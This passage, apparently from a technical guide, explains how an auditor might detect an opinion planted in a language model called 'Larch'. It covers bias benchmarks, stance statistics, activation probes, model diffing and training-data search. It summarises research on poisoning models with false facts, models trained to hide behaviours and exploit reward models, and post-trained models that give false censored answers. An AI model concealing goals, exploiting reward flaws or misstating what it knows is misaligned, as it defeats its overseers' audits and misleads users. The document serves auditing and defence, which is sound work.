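The wording of the prompts can bias the measured stance. *Templated or fully synthetic?* (Chalkidis, 2026) compared fill-in-the-blank prompts with prompts that a language model wrote to imitate real ones. One test used neutral requests for information about climate change and scored the answers from −2 (wholly on the side of urgency) to +2. GPT 5.4 mini scored −1.63 with the templates and −0.39 with the imitations. The templates contained the phrase "the climate change and the appropriate policy response", and Chalkidis thinks the model treated this as an assertion that the problem is severe.

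Across 18 neutral combinations of topic and task, the model scored 0.48 points from neutral on average with the templates and 0.07 with the imitations. Climate change and the war in Ukraine account for 85% of the difference, so the choice between templates and imitations mattered much less on the other four topics. Nobody knows the model's true position, so a score nearer zero isn't necessarily more accurate. Still, an auditor should be wary of a supposedly neutral prompt about "the bottle litter problem", because the word "problem" already implies a view.

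A model that writes a one-sided speech when a user asks for one is mostly following instructions. Chalkidis argues that requests for information or for an opinion reveal more about the model's own stance.

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test of about 500 questions on 100 topics, with the questions on each topic phrased from five political positions. A grader scores the answers from 0 to 1 for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, presenting political opinions as the model's own, covering one side more than the other, and refusing without a good reason. The highest, and so worst, scores were 0.138 for o3 and 0.107 for GPT-4o, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. Even the reference answers that OpenAI wrote to illustrate objectivity scored above zero.

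This overall score measures the amount of bias but not its direction, so it cannot replace a stance score. OpenAI also estimates that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's answers to real users show signs of political bias. But most users are not asking about politics, so this figure is little help in judging a model's answers on one dispute.

### Pairs with the sides swapped

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test that uses pairs of prompts, such as a request to argue for the Democrats' health policy and another to argue for the Republicans'. A grader judges whether the model engaged equally well with both. Over 1,350 pairs on 150 topics, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% for even-handedness, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. Anthropic ran GPT-5 and Gemini without a system prompt and the other models with one, so the conditions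 were not quite equal.

Swapping the sides cancels some errors. If Larch tends to choose whichever option comes first, asking "deposits or kerbside collection?" and then "kerbside collection or deposits?" produces one answer for each side. But a model can write equally good essays for both sides and still recommend deposits whenever someone asks what their town should do. An uneven pair of essays is also ambiguous, because one side may have more published evidence.

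An implanted opinion on one topic barely changes an average over many topics, so the auditor needs a separate score for each. If Anthropic's 1,350 pairs are evenly spread, each topic has nine, and a model that was completely one-sided on a single topic would lose only 0.7 percentage points (9/1,350). Lamerton and Roger found in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) that auditors often miss a hidden preference when they do not know whom it favours.

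Graders have leanings too. Anthropic's grader, Claude Sonnet 4.5, agreed with GPT-5 about even-handedness on 92% of a sample, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed only 85% of the time. This shows the two models apply the instructions similarly, but they could share a leaning. Their results differed most for Llama 4. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one response sounded helpful but did not do what the user asked.

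An auditor can test a grader directly. *PoliticsBench* (2026) gave three graders one left-leaning, one right-leaning and one balanced answer. The graders clearly distinguished the three answers but did not place the balanced one exactly in the centre. In *Poli-Bias* (2026), which deals with international conflicts, hiding the countries' names from the graders made little difference to the scores. With Larch, the auditor could replace "deposit scheme" and "kerbside collection" with "Plan A" and "Plan B", although the arguments would often reveal which plan was which.

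### Likelihoods of matched sentences

An auditor who has the model's weights can measure its stance without a grader. A language model assigns a probability to every possible continuation of a text, so the auditor can write two sentences that differ only in which side they favour and check which one the model assigns a higher probability. Zhang and colleagues scored their poisoned models in much this way. The method suits base models, which often don't answer questions, and it can detect biases too slight to change what a model writes.

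However, one sentence may be more probable than another just because it is shorter or uses commoner words. The auditor can remove much of this effect by measuring the same two sentences after an unrelated prompt:

*lean = [log P(D | q) − log P(K | q)] − [log P(D | u) − log P(K | u)]*

Here *D* is the sentence favouring deposits, *K* the one favouring kerbside collection, *q* a question about bottles and *u* the unrelated prompt. Suppose that, with natural logarithms, the first bracket is 1.5, which makes *D* about 4.5 times as probable as *K*. If the second bracket is 1.2, most of that advantage comes from the wording. Subtracting it leaves a lean of 0.3, a factor of only 1.35.

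Even then, the result applies only to the two sentences compared. Larch might assign nearly all its probability to continuations that take no side, so a user might never see the lean. The auditor should use many pairs of sentences and check the result against what Larch writes.

### Choosing a comparison

None of the comparisons open to an auditor is a neutral zero point.

Models from different developers, which share much of their web text, also give very similar answers. In IssueBench, Röttger and colleagues measured the difference between each pair of models on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1. No pair had an average difference above 0.02 across all the neutrally phrased issues. *The Model as One Rater Among Several* (2026), which uses models to rate political positions, describes agreement among nine models as "nine correlated readings".

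This similarity can help an auditor notice a model that differs from the others on one question. The IssueBench models differed most on two issues, both about Chinese politics. Qwen, the only model family from a Chinese developer, was more neutral on one and more positive on the other.

The auditor also has to decide what to hold fixed. *Do language models favor their home countries?* compares one model's ratings of several leaders, and several models' ratings of one leader. On average, DeepSeek rated Xi Jinping no higher than it rated other leaders, but higher than other models did. An auditor could therefore accurately report either that DeepSeek favours Xi or that it doesn't, depending on which comparison they used.

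An earlier version of Larch has more in common with the current one than any rival does. If it scored 55% on deposits last year, something has changed since then. Developers usually change a lot between versions, because they add data, adjust filters and redo post-training. Some drift is ordinary. *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports slightly more bias in newer Qwen models than in older ones of the same size. If the planted text was already in last year's training data, the two versions may look the same.

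A campaign in English might leave Larch's answers in Finnish unchanged, so a lean that appears in only one language is a useful clue. But answers vary between languages anyway. In *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), five models answered the Political Compass questionnaire in English, Spanish and French. Four or five of the ten pairs of models changed order between English and another language, although some of those pairs were nearly tied.

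A model's intended language also doesn't reliably predict its stance. Kamińska and Klynina (2026) tested Google's Gemma 3 and three adaptations of it on Russian narratives about the war in Ukraine in *Friend or Foe?*. When they asked in Russian, a version adapted for Ukrainian users resisted these narratives least, and the one adapted for Russian users rejected them most strongly.

Neighbouring questions help to separate a lean about bottles from a general enthusiasm for take-back schemes. Suppose comparable models average 54% on bottle deposits and 55% on take-back schemes for batteries and old clothes, while Larch scores 78% and 60%:

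*(78 − 54) − (60 − 55) = 24 − 5 = 19 percentage points*

By this estimate, 19 points of Larch's lean are specific to bottles. The true figure is higher if planted text about bottles also shifted Larch's answers about batteries.

Public opinion is a reference point outside the models. Röttger and colleagues compared the IssueBench models with American voters on 20 issues. The models were closer to Democrats than to Republicans on 17 issues, and more extreme than the voters of either party on 10. This comparison doesn't settle whether the models are biased, because voters can be wrong about the evidence.

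### How precise is a score of 64%?

Suppose the auditor tests Larch on another dispute, whether councils should empty household bins every fortnight instead of every week. The test has 400 paired prompts, with each pair counting as one item. Larch favours fortnightly collection on 256 of them, which is a stance score of 64%. If the 400 pairs were independent, the standard error would be:

*√(0.64 × 0.36 / 400) = 0.024, or 2.4 percentage points*

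A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, from 59.3% to 68.7%. If comparable models score 54%, Larch looks unusual.

But hardly anyone can think of 400 unrelated questions about bins. More likely, the auditor wrote 40 and worded each in ten ways. If Larch favours fortnightly collection in nine wordings of a question, it will probably do so in the tenth, which therefore adds little information. To allow for this, statisticians multiply the variance by a *design effect*:

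*design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ*

Here *m* is the number of wordings per question, and *ρ* is the correlation between results for different wordings of the same question. When *ρ* is 0, the wordings act like separate questions, and when it is 1, they all give the same result.

| ρ | Design effect | Equivalent number of independent pairs | Standard error (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
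| 0 | 1 | 400 | 2.4 | 59.3% to 68.7% |
| 0.2 | 2.8 | 143 | 4.0 | 56.1% to 71.9% |
| 0.5 | 5.5 | 73 | 5.6 | 53.0% to 75.0% |
| 1 | 10 | 40 | 7.6 | 49.1% to 78.9% |

With a correlation of 0.5, the interval includes 54%, the figure for comparable models. With a correlation of 1, it includes an even split, and the standard error is 3.2 times the simple one. Increases of that size occur in practice. *evalci* (2026), a paper on a statistics library, cites Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) as finding that standard errors can more than triple when they account for repeated sampling of the same item.

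Adding more wordings of each question barely reduces the standard error. With a correlation of 0.5, going from 10 wordings per question to 100 would reduce it only from 5.6 points to 5.4. Writing another 40 questions, with 10 wordings each, would reduce it to 4.0.

The auditor can also gain precision by giving a comparable model the same questions and calculating the difference on each one. If the 40 differences average 10 points with a standard deviation of 20, the standard error is 20/√40, or 3.2 points. The interval for the average difference then runs from roughly 4 to 16 points, which excludes zero.

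One comparison model is too few, since every model has quirks. Even with five, Larch would score highest one time in six by chance if all six models were interchangeable. An auditor who screens 200 disputes at the usual 5% threshold should also expect about ten false alarms, so any dispute that stands out needs a second test with fresh questions.

### Excluding other causes

The easiest way to tell whether a lean comes from retrieved pages is to turn off web search. Published evaluations may not help with this, as OpenAI excluded behaviour tied to web search from its test. If the lean shrinks but doesn't disappear when search is off, it may come from both search results and training data, because the same planted page can appear in both.

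The auditor should also remove the system prompt. That is impossible in a consumer app, where the company adds its own. An API usually allows it, but only an auditor who runs the weights can be certain nothing else precedes the question. It makes sense to report the score with the usual system prompt too, since that is what users get. Anthropic's prompt for Claude includes instructions to be even-handed, and the company found that the prompt can substantially change the responses.

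The auditor needs to count refusals separately because they can change the stance score. Suppose Larch declines to answer 60 of 200 items and favours deposits on 105 of the other 140. Its stance score is 75% if the auditor excludes the refusals and 52.5% if the auditor includes them. If most of the refusals come when users ask for the case against deposits, the cause is more likely to be a rule from post-training than text from the web.

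Post-training can also make a model give false answers on subjects it has accurate information about. Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, studied this in open models from Chinese developers. The censorship is in the weights, so it remains when someone runs a downloaded model without the developer's software.

They started with 960 questions on 12 sensitive topics, such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests, and kept the 90 that the model Qwen3-32B answered least accurately. Because of this selection, the error rates do not represent the model's answers in general. The Qwen models they tested often made false claims but occasionally answered the same question correctly, which models that had learned only the false version could hardly have done.

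Three techniques most reliably made the model's answers more truthful: dropping the chat format so that the model continues a text, showing it truthful answers to other questions first, and fine-tuning it on honest answers about unrelated subjects. None eliminated the false answers completely.

An auditor can try the first two on Larch. If it readily argues for kerbside collection outside the chat format, post-training may be restricting what the assistant says. But this test works better for facts than for opinions. Casademunt and colleagues ended one of their prompts by introducing an "Unbiased AI", which invites the model to play a character. If that character gives an accurate account of Tiananmen, the model must have learned the facts. On a contested question, most models can argue either side on request, so a good argument for kerbside collection doesn't show that Larch itself favours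 it.

Some models show their reasoning before they answer, which can reveal a restriction. In *Do language models favor their home countries?*, DeepSeek's reasoning about Xi routinely mentioned avoiding "sensitive topics" that did not come up in its final answer. A model may still have such a restriction even if its reasoning doesn't mention one.

Comparing the base model with the assistant helps locate the cause of a lean. The lean probably comes from post-training if only the assistant shows it, and from pretraining if only the base model does. The auditor should use the same format for both models, preferably matched sentences, because a base model that doesn't answer the question can look neutral.

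Researchers disagree about whether base models or fine-tuned ones are usually more biased. *MillStone* (2025) summarises a 2024 study by Rozado in which base models were relatively unbiased and fine-tuned ones leaned left. *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in Large Language Models* reports the reverse for politicians, countries and companies, with an average bias of 0.432 in base models and 0.346 in instruction-tuned ones. That difference is small, and elsewhere the paper describes bias as weaker in base models, so neither pattern can safely be assumed for a single dispute.

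If Larch's base model also favours deposits, the cause is probably in the pretraining data, whether that is broad evidence or a planted slice.

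## What the model's internals can reveal

Suppose Larch's base model does favour deposits, and the developer will share the model's weights but not its training data. An auditor can then run Larch and examine the numbers it computes while answering. This can help the auditor see which subjects a training stage emphasised and how the model represents a particular claim. But the published experiments mostly use models that researchers deliberately altered by training them on a concentrated set of documents. Such changes are much easier to detect than the effect of 300 blog posts in a web-sized corpus.

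### Activations and probes

A language model represents each token as a list of thousands of numbers and passes the list through a series of layers. Each layer adjusts the numbers using information from earlier tokens. The list at one layer and one token is called an *activation*. The activation at the end of the sentence "deposit schemes reduce litter" reflects the whole sentence. After the final layer, the model converts the list into a score, called a *logit*, for every possible next token, and then converts the logits into probabilities.

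To make a linear probe for truth, the auditor collects statements that are clearly true or clearly false, runs the model on them and records the activation *h* at the end of each one. The auditor then fits a weight for each number in *h*, and a constant *b*, so that the formula below gives values near 1 for the true statements and near 0 for the false ones.

*z = w · h + b*

*p(true) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)*

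*w · h* means multiplying each number in the activation by its weight and adding the results. If an activation had only two numbers, 2 and 1, with weights of 1.5 and −1 and *b* = −0.5, then *z* would be 3 − 1 − 0.5 = 1.5 and the probability would be 0.82. The auditor then checks the probe on statements not used to fit it.

Probes can pick up political leanings too. *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* (2025) reports on probes for attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, in Llama-3.1-8B. The best head gave an accuracy of 0.90, which may be slightly too high, since the top score among about 1,000 heads will be partly due to luck. *Steering* the model, which means adding a multiple of the political direction to its activations, moved its answers towards the chosen side with all 11 wordings of the prompt. Directions taken from English text also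 worked in Turkish, Romanian, Slovenian and French.

A probe can therefore detect political leaning in a model's internals, and that leaning affects what the model writes. But Llama-3.1-8B is an ordinary released model. Any model that predicts political text well has to distinguish left from right, so a probe like this should work whether or not anyone implanted an opinion.

### Whether a planted fact looks different

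In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues tested whether planted claims look different from ordinary knowledge. They put 24 false facts, one at a time, into Llama 3.3 70B, which was already post-trained. For each fact, a language model wrote 40,000 documents that treated it as true, such as news articles and textbook passages. They then trained Llama on these documents and 40,000 ordinary web pages.

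The researchers first tested how widely the models applied each planted claim. For the false claim that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F, they had the model write code for a smart oven, explain safety rules for bakery kitchens and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. The trained models mostly relied on the planted claims, even in tasks several steps removed from them.

Researchers challenged models that had been trained to accept false claims. They told each model that it had just learned something false and should answer from first principles, asked it to find the errors in a text that repeated the claim, and had another model argue against the claim for four turns. The models continued to treat most of the planted facts as true, but rejected some of the blatantly false ones. A model trained to accept that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law in physics problems, yet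 identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

Slocum and colleagues fitted an ordinary truth probe to 200 general-knowledge questions. On the planted facts, the probe mostly classed the false version as true and the true version as false, again except for the most blatant falsehoods. This is weaker evidence of belief than it seems, because a system prompt asserting the false fact had a similar effect on the probe, and models that had only the prompt often abandoned the claim when challenged. A truth probe may partly reflect what the model is going along with at the moment.

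They therefore ran a stricter test on the smaller Llama 3.1 8B. They planted 20 false facts and 20 true ones in it, and added 20 ordinary facts that needed no planting. They fitted a probe to 59 of the 60 and tested it on the one left out, repeating this for each fact. Because some of the planted facts were true, the probe could not succeed just by recognising synthetic text.

| Kind of false claim | Example | Under challenge | Stricter probe |
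|---|---|---|---|
| Blatant | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Often gives way | Detects it |
| Subtle and technical | Roman concrete heals itself by absorbing methane | Mostly holds | Detects it |
| Event before the model's training data ends | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to the LIV tour in 2022 | Mostly holds | Misses 3 of 5 |
| Event after the data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | Mostly holds | Misses all |

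An auditor of Larch would do worse than this, because they would not have the labelled examples that the researchers had. To test each planted falsehood, the researchers fitted the probe to 19 others, all correctly labelled and made in the same way.

The probe may also have been partly detecting style. The synthetic documents contained more words expressing surprise than web text does, and asking the models whether they held any surprising beliefs often led them to state the planted fact. An auditor can ask Larch that question with little effort, though a campaign of plainly written posts might not leave the same clue.

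In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger decoded activations from the middle layers of Qwen3-8B into words. They measured how strongly "false", "wrong" and similar words appeared while the model processed an answer that relied on a claim. A model trained on documents about a false fact no longer flagged that fact as false, but it did flag false facts it had not trained on, so it had kept its general ability to represent things as false.

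Plausibility explains much of the pattern. On most of their tests, Slocum and colleagues found that the probability the original model gave to a false answer accounted for about 60% of the variation in how well training implanted the false fact. An implausible claim contradicts much of what a model has learned, which makes it brittle and easier for a probe to detect. Contested opinions mostly resemble plausible claims. A model trained on both sides of the bottle dispute has no settled knowledge for a pro-deposit text to contradict, so an implanted opinion should be fairly easy to produce and should look ordinary in the model's internals.

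### Comparing two versions of a model

An auditor can look for what changed between two versions of a model, instead of checking whether one model looks odd. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) did this in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* with 33 fine-tuned models of 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned false facts from synthetic documents, six had been trained on harmful advice, six played a word-guessing game with a secret word, and one had acquired a preference for cats from lists of numbers.

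Their method, the *Activation Difference Lens*, works like this:

1. Give both versions the same 10,000 pieces of ordinary web text, which need have nothing to do with the fine-tuning.
2. For each of the first five tokens, take the activation at the middle layer of the later version and subtract the earlier version's activation.
3. Average the differences over all the texts, separately for each position.
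4. Convert the averages into the words they most resemble, and also add them to the later model's activations to see what it then writes.

Fine-tuning changes a model's internal activations, and averaging the difference across texts cancels out what is peculiar to one text and keeps what changed everywhere. For a model that had learned false baking facts, the words decoded from this average difference included "culinary". When researchers steered the model with the average difference and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it produced text about a cake-baking method.

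They then gave the results to an auditing agent built on GPT-5, which could also send five prompts to both versions. The agent identified at least the broad aim of the fine-tuning in 91% of the models. The best agent without the results did so in 39%, even with 50 prompts. For detailed answers, the rates were 30% with the results and 1% without them.

For the false-fact models, naming the topic was enough to count as identifying the broad aim. If someone had fine-tuned Larch on pro-deposit documents, an auditor might learn that the documents were about returning bottles but not which side they took. That would still be useful, because the auditor would know what to ask about.

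The trace weakened considerably when the researchers added just 4,000 ordinary web documents to the 40,000 synthetic ones. With 40,000 ordinary documents added, no agent averaged above 2 out of 5. The planted belief also weakened in one small Llama model, which would account for some of the trace's decline, but it weakened less in two other models.

Minder and colleagues also have evidence about why the trace exists. When they removed the average difference from the activations, the models got worse at predicting the fine-tuning documents and, in two of three cases, better at predicting ordinary text. If every training document is about cake, a model can reduce its errors by expecting cake everywhere. If hardly any documents are about bottles, expecting bottles everywhere would increase its errors, so training should not leave this kind of trace.

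A newer method copes better with dilution. Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, compare the two versions' logits instead of their activations. For each possible next token *v* after a stretch of text *x*, they calculate:

*Δᵥ(x) = logit of v in the later version − logit of v in the earlier version*

Diff Mining lists the 100 tokens with the largest increases at each position in about 1,000 texts, then counts which tokens are listed most often. This can reveal tokens that have become more likely but are still too improbable for the model to write. Diff Mining found more relevant tokens than the Activation Difference Lens at every mixture tested, up to two ordinary documents for each one about the target subject. It needs no access to activations, but both versions of the model must use the same tokenizer.

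Both methods compare a checkpoint from before the training in question with one from after it. Comparing Larch's base model with the assistant would show what post-training changed, but text planted in pretraining has already affected both. The auditor would need a checkpoint from before Larch was trained on the slice. Even then, the differences between the two checkpoints would also reflect everything else Larch was trained on in between.

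Investigators can also compare a model with a rival model. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, trained a *crosscoder*, which breaks the activations of two models into a common list of recurring patterns, or *features*, and reserved some features for one model alone. They found a feature for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party in Qwen3-8B and one for American exceptionalism in a Llama model. Qwen produced propaganda when they strengthened its feature and gave a more truthful answer about Tiananmen Square when they suppressed it.

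Jiralerspong and Bricken had expected to find ideological features because of earlier work, and most of the features exclusive to one model matched no meaningful difference in behaviour. Crosscoders with fewer reserved features found the broad Party feature but missed some narrower ones on subjects like Taiwan. A leaning on bottle deposits would be narrower still. Jiralerspong and Bricken also make no claim about whether the features came from deliberate training or from the data, which an auditor would most like to know.

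### Watching a belief change

In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2026) tracked false beliefs as they formed. They continued pretraining Qwen2.5 models of up to 7 billion parameters on statements about 52 well-known facts, such as the capital of France. They varied the share of false statements, then asked the models questions.

| Wrong statements in the training text | Planted answers afterwards |
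|---|---|
| 10% | 5% to 9% |
| 50% | 27% to 33% |
| 90% or 100% | More than 55% |

Unclear answers did not become more common, so the models mostly switched from one answer to the other without becoming less certain. An auditor should not expect an implanted opinion to show up as hesitation.

The switches often came suddenly, after long periods with little change. When every statement was wrong, a shift became visible after about 1,000 training steps. The paper equates this to about 100,000 tokens, but its batch settings allow for up to a million.

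These percentages are shares of the statements about the same facts, not of the whole corpus. At 10%, the model was trained on nine correct statements for every wrong one. The results fit the idea that the effect of planted text depends on its share of the text on the same question. They can't confirm it, because the number of wrong statements rose along with their share, as it did in the experiments by Graf and colleagues.

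Churina and colleagues then looked for the change inside the models. In the 3-billion-parameter model, the wrong answers took over in roughly the last third of its 36 layers. Copying a single layer's activation from the clean model into the poisoned one, a technique called *activation patching*, restored the correct answer in up to 56.8% of cases. Late layers were likely to look important in this test regardless, because little computation follows them that could undo the copy. Patching also requires a clean version of the model, and an auditor with one could measure dependence directly.

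The training also made the poisoned models much worse at a test of commonsense reasoning, and after longer training their explanations broke down into repetition. A few hundred posts scattered through pretraining would not produce such obvious signs of poisoning.

### Audits with a hidden opinion to find

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing opinions. It uses 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours and then trained not to admit it. Two of the behaviours resemble opinions: scepticism about regulating AI when specific legislation comes up, and a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. An auditing agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses per run, and a run succeeded if any guess was right.

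Two of the tools read activations. A *sparse autoencoder* breaks them into labelled features, much as a crosscoder does for two models. An *activation oracle* is a language model trained to describe another model's activations in words. Other tools use a helper model to write batches of varied prompts. The table shows how often the agent found the scepticism about regulation in a model that had learned it from synthetic documents.

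| Tools | Successful runs out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 1 |
| Chat and sparse autoencoder | 8 |
| Chat and activation oracle | 14 |
| Chat and batches of answers with the opening words supplied | 15 |
| Chat and batches of raw text to continue | 15 |

The sparse autoencoder found features about AI governance and criticism of government, which led the agent to ask ordinary questions about AI policy. The model's answers revealed the bias. But the batches of prompts did at least as well without access to activations. The researchers had also used this model while developing their tools, so the scores may be higher than they would be on an unfamiliar one.

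Across all 14 behaviours, tools that used activations raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on document-trained models with the milder kind of concealment training. They made little difference on comparable models trained on example conversations. On models with tougher concealment training, they lowered the success rate by about 4 points. The batches of raw text were the best tool overall, with a 58% success rate.

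The synthetic documents in this study described tests in which the model had shown its hidden behaviour. Documents from a real campaign would instead argue against regulation, and text that argues a case may leave different traces.

The auditing game mentioned near the start comes from *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025). The model in the game had learned of 52 invented biases in *reward models*, the systems that score answers during post-training, and had learned to hide its aim of exploiting them. Sheshadri and colleagues report that three of the four human teams found this objective. Those three teams also had the training data, so their success is only weak evidence about what auditors can learn from the weights alone.

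Kocher and colleagues later ran Diff Mining on an open replication of that model and found tokens related to at least a third of the 52 biases. One bias was that reward models prefer recipes containing chocolate, and "chocolate" was among the top ten tokens. Some other matches, like "math" and "Tech", are obvious only to someone who already knows the bias. The results also depended on the choice of text. Spanish text brought out words for colours, which matched a bias that applied only to answers in Spanish. For Larch, an auditor could try text about household waste in several languages, as well as random web pages.

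### From concentrated training to scattered text

These test models are known to be unusual. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) lists easily interpreted traces, lower realism and damage to capabilities among the known limitations of fine-tuning on synthetic documents. The Activation Difference Lens mostly failed when half the documents were ordinary, whereas Larch's 300 documents, which total 150,000 tokens, would make up about one token in 40 million of a corpus the size of Olmo 3's.

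The discouraging results seem more likely than the encouraging ones to apply to pretraining on a broad corpus. Readable traces depend on concentrated training, which such pretraining lacks. The finding that plausible false facts can pass for ordinary knowledge doesn't obviously depend on concentrated training. Slocum and colleagues obtained that result with a mix of synthetic documents and web pages in equal numbers.

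Activations can also carry information about when a model learned something. Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025), in *Fresh in memory*, fine-tuned a small Llama model on six similar datasets in sequence. Linear probes could distinguish early material from late with about 90% accuracy, even for names not used to fit the probes. This might help if a developer had added the suspect text in a recent update, but it would help much less if the 300 documents were shuffled throughout pretraining. Knowing when the model learned something is also not evidence of who wrote the text or why.

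### Why an opinion is harder to probe than a fact

A truth probe is fitted to statements known to be true or false. "Cakes bake at 450°F" can be labelled this way, but "deposit schemes are better than kerbside collection" combines factual questions about cost and return rates with a judgement about how much inconvenience people should accept. If a truth probe scores that sentence at 0.9, Larch may favour deposits, or the sentence may resemble common claims. The auditor could probe the opposite sentence too, and test both sentences on comparable models, but would still be using the probe for something it was not fitted to measure. Slocum and colleagues acknowledge that they studied isolated factual beliefs, not values.

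A model might also learn that other people hold an opinion without adopting it. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) describes training on about 56,000 synthetic documents, or 200 million tokens, set in a world where people had come to see reward hacking as helpful for AI safety. Reward hacking means exploiting flaws in how training scores a model. The training was meant to stop models that learned to reward hack from becoming misaligned more broadly, but it did not work. Although the experiment tested conduct rather than a stance on a public dispute, it gives some reason to doubt that documents describing an attitude will implant it as easily as documents can implant a fact.

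An auditor may learn more by testing the factual claims that support an opinion. For example, posts that favor bottle deposits might repeat an invented figure for how many bottles these schemes recover. If Larch uses that figure in its calculations and still gives it when challenged, while comparable models don't produce it, the auditor can search the training data for the figure.

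## Searching the training data for text that carries the opinion

If Larch's developer shares the training data, the auditor needs to narrow billions of documents to a few thousand worth reading. If the developer refuses, the auditor can search a public approximation, such as a Common Crawl release from the right period. A match there shows that the text was on the web, though the developer's filters may have removed it before training.

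### Keyword search

BM25 scores each document by adding up a contribution from every word in the query:

*contribution of a word = rarity × f × (k + 1) / (f + k × (1 − b + b × L))*

Here *f* is how often the word occurs in the document, *L* is the document's length divided by the average length, and *k* and *b* are constants, often set to 1.2 and 0.75. Rarity is roughly the logarithm of the number of documents in the corpus divided by the number that contain the word, so a word found in one document in a million counts about twice as much as a word found in one in a thousand. Repeating a word has limited effect, so in a document of average length, ten mentions count less than twice as much as one.

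For Larch, the query "bottle deposit scheme refund" should find most documents that discuss the subject in those terms, but it will miss a post about "getting 20p back on your empties". BM25 also ignores word order, and it ranks an attack on deposits as highly as a defence of them.

### Long exact matches

An auditor who already has a suspicious sentence can count its copies in the training data. Search tools do this quickly with a *suffix array*, a list of every position in the corpus sorted alphabetically by the text that follows it, which puts all copies of a phrase next to each other. *Infini-gram mini* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used a compressed version to index 46 terabytes of text, including three Common Crawl releases from early 2025. Indexing took the equivalent of 50 days on one large server, but counting a short phrase then took less than half a second.

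The auditor can also start from Larch's answers. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, describe a tool that does this for the Allen Institute's OLMo models. It searches 4.6 trillion tokens of training data in about 4.5 seconds per answer:

1. Find the longest stretches of the answer that occur word for word in the training data.
2. Multiply the frequencies of the tokens in each stretch, and keep the stretches with the lowest products, which tend to be long and unusual. A 450-token answer keeps 23.
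3. Fetch up to ten documents for each stretch, chosen at random if there are more.
4. Merge overlapping stretches, and rank the documents by BM25 against the question and answer.

The ten-document limit could hide a campaign. If all 300 of Larch's suspicious documents contained the same sentence, OLMoTrace would fetch only ten of them, so the auditor should count the copies separately. Merging can also mislead because, as *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026) points out, a merged stretch may not occur in full anywhere in the corpus.

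Liu, Blanton and colleagues warn against treating the documents as causes of the answer. Shared phrases may have little to do with the stance. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) used OLMoTrace on a model's moral judgements and found 86% of the matching tokens in the model's reasoning and about 1% in its decisions. The decisions were presumably much shorter, which would account for some of the difference. Still, Larch's phrasing could come from documents that take no side on deposits.

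Small changes in wording break exact matches. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested this on code with renamed variables. On passages longer than 15 tokens, OLMoTrace was 30 to 45 points worse than a more flexible method at ranking the true source near the top.

In *SoftMatcha 2*, Yoneda, Matsushita and colleagues (2026) present a search method that allows similar words, insertions and deletions. They searched 1.4 trillion tokens for questions from AI benchmarks. Exact matching flagged 338 of 2,564 questions. Their method flagged another 36, and a manual check confirmed 29 of those. The method compares single words, so it cannot match "U.S." with "United States" and would probably miss a fully rewritten post.

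### Copies and near-copies

Near-duplicate clustering needs no query, so it can turn up a campaign on a subject the auditor has not thought of. The usual method is *MinHash*. *Mix, MinHash, and Match* (2025) describes a typical version:

1. Break each document into overlapping strings of five characters. The similarity *s* of two documents is the number of strings they share divided by the number of different strings in the two combined.
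2. Convert the strings into numbers with 112 different scrambling functions, and keep the smallest number from each. Two documents agree on any one of these with probability *s*.
3. Split the 112 numbers into 14 bands of eight, and compare only documents that agree on a whole band.
4. Cluster the pairs whose estimated similarity is at least 0.8.

The chance that the method compares two documents at all is:

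*P = 1 − (1 − s⁸)¹⁴*

This is 92% for a similarity of 0.8 but only 5% for 0.5, the similarity of two equally long documents that share two-thirds of their strings. To find edited copies, an auditor could use 28 bands of four, which raises the 5% to 84%, and lower the threshold in step 4. The auditor would then have many more false matches to check.

Repeated comments are harder to find. If someone posts the same 100-word comment under two unrelated 900-word articles, the similarity of the two pages is only about 0.05, so the auditor has to compare passages instead of whole pages. MinHash can miss repeated text even in ordinary collections. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), which describes a corpus of old Polish texts, reports that about 6% of sampled documents still had at least half their text elsewhere in the corpus after MinHash deduplication.

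Developers use the same methods to remove copies before training, which also removes evidence of how widely a text was posted. Ettinger and colleagues deleted exact copies across the whole Olmo 3 corpus, then near-copies within each of 32 parts, then repeated passages. If a campaign posted one article on 300 sites, the final corpus might contain it only once.

The auditor should ask for the data from before deduplication, or at least for the sizes of the duplicate clusters. *FineWeb2* (2025) describes a web corpus that keeps one document per cluster and records the cluster's original size. *Fine PT-PT Web* (2026) also suggests a higher training weight for documents from larger clusters, with a cap for very large ones. A developer who used those weights would give a widely copied post more influence, even though only one copy remained.

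### Similar meanings and opposite sides

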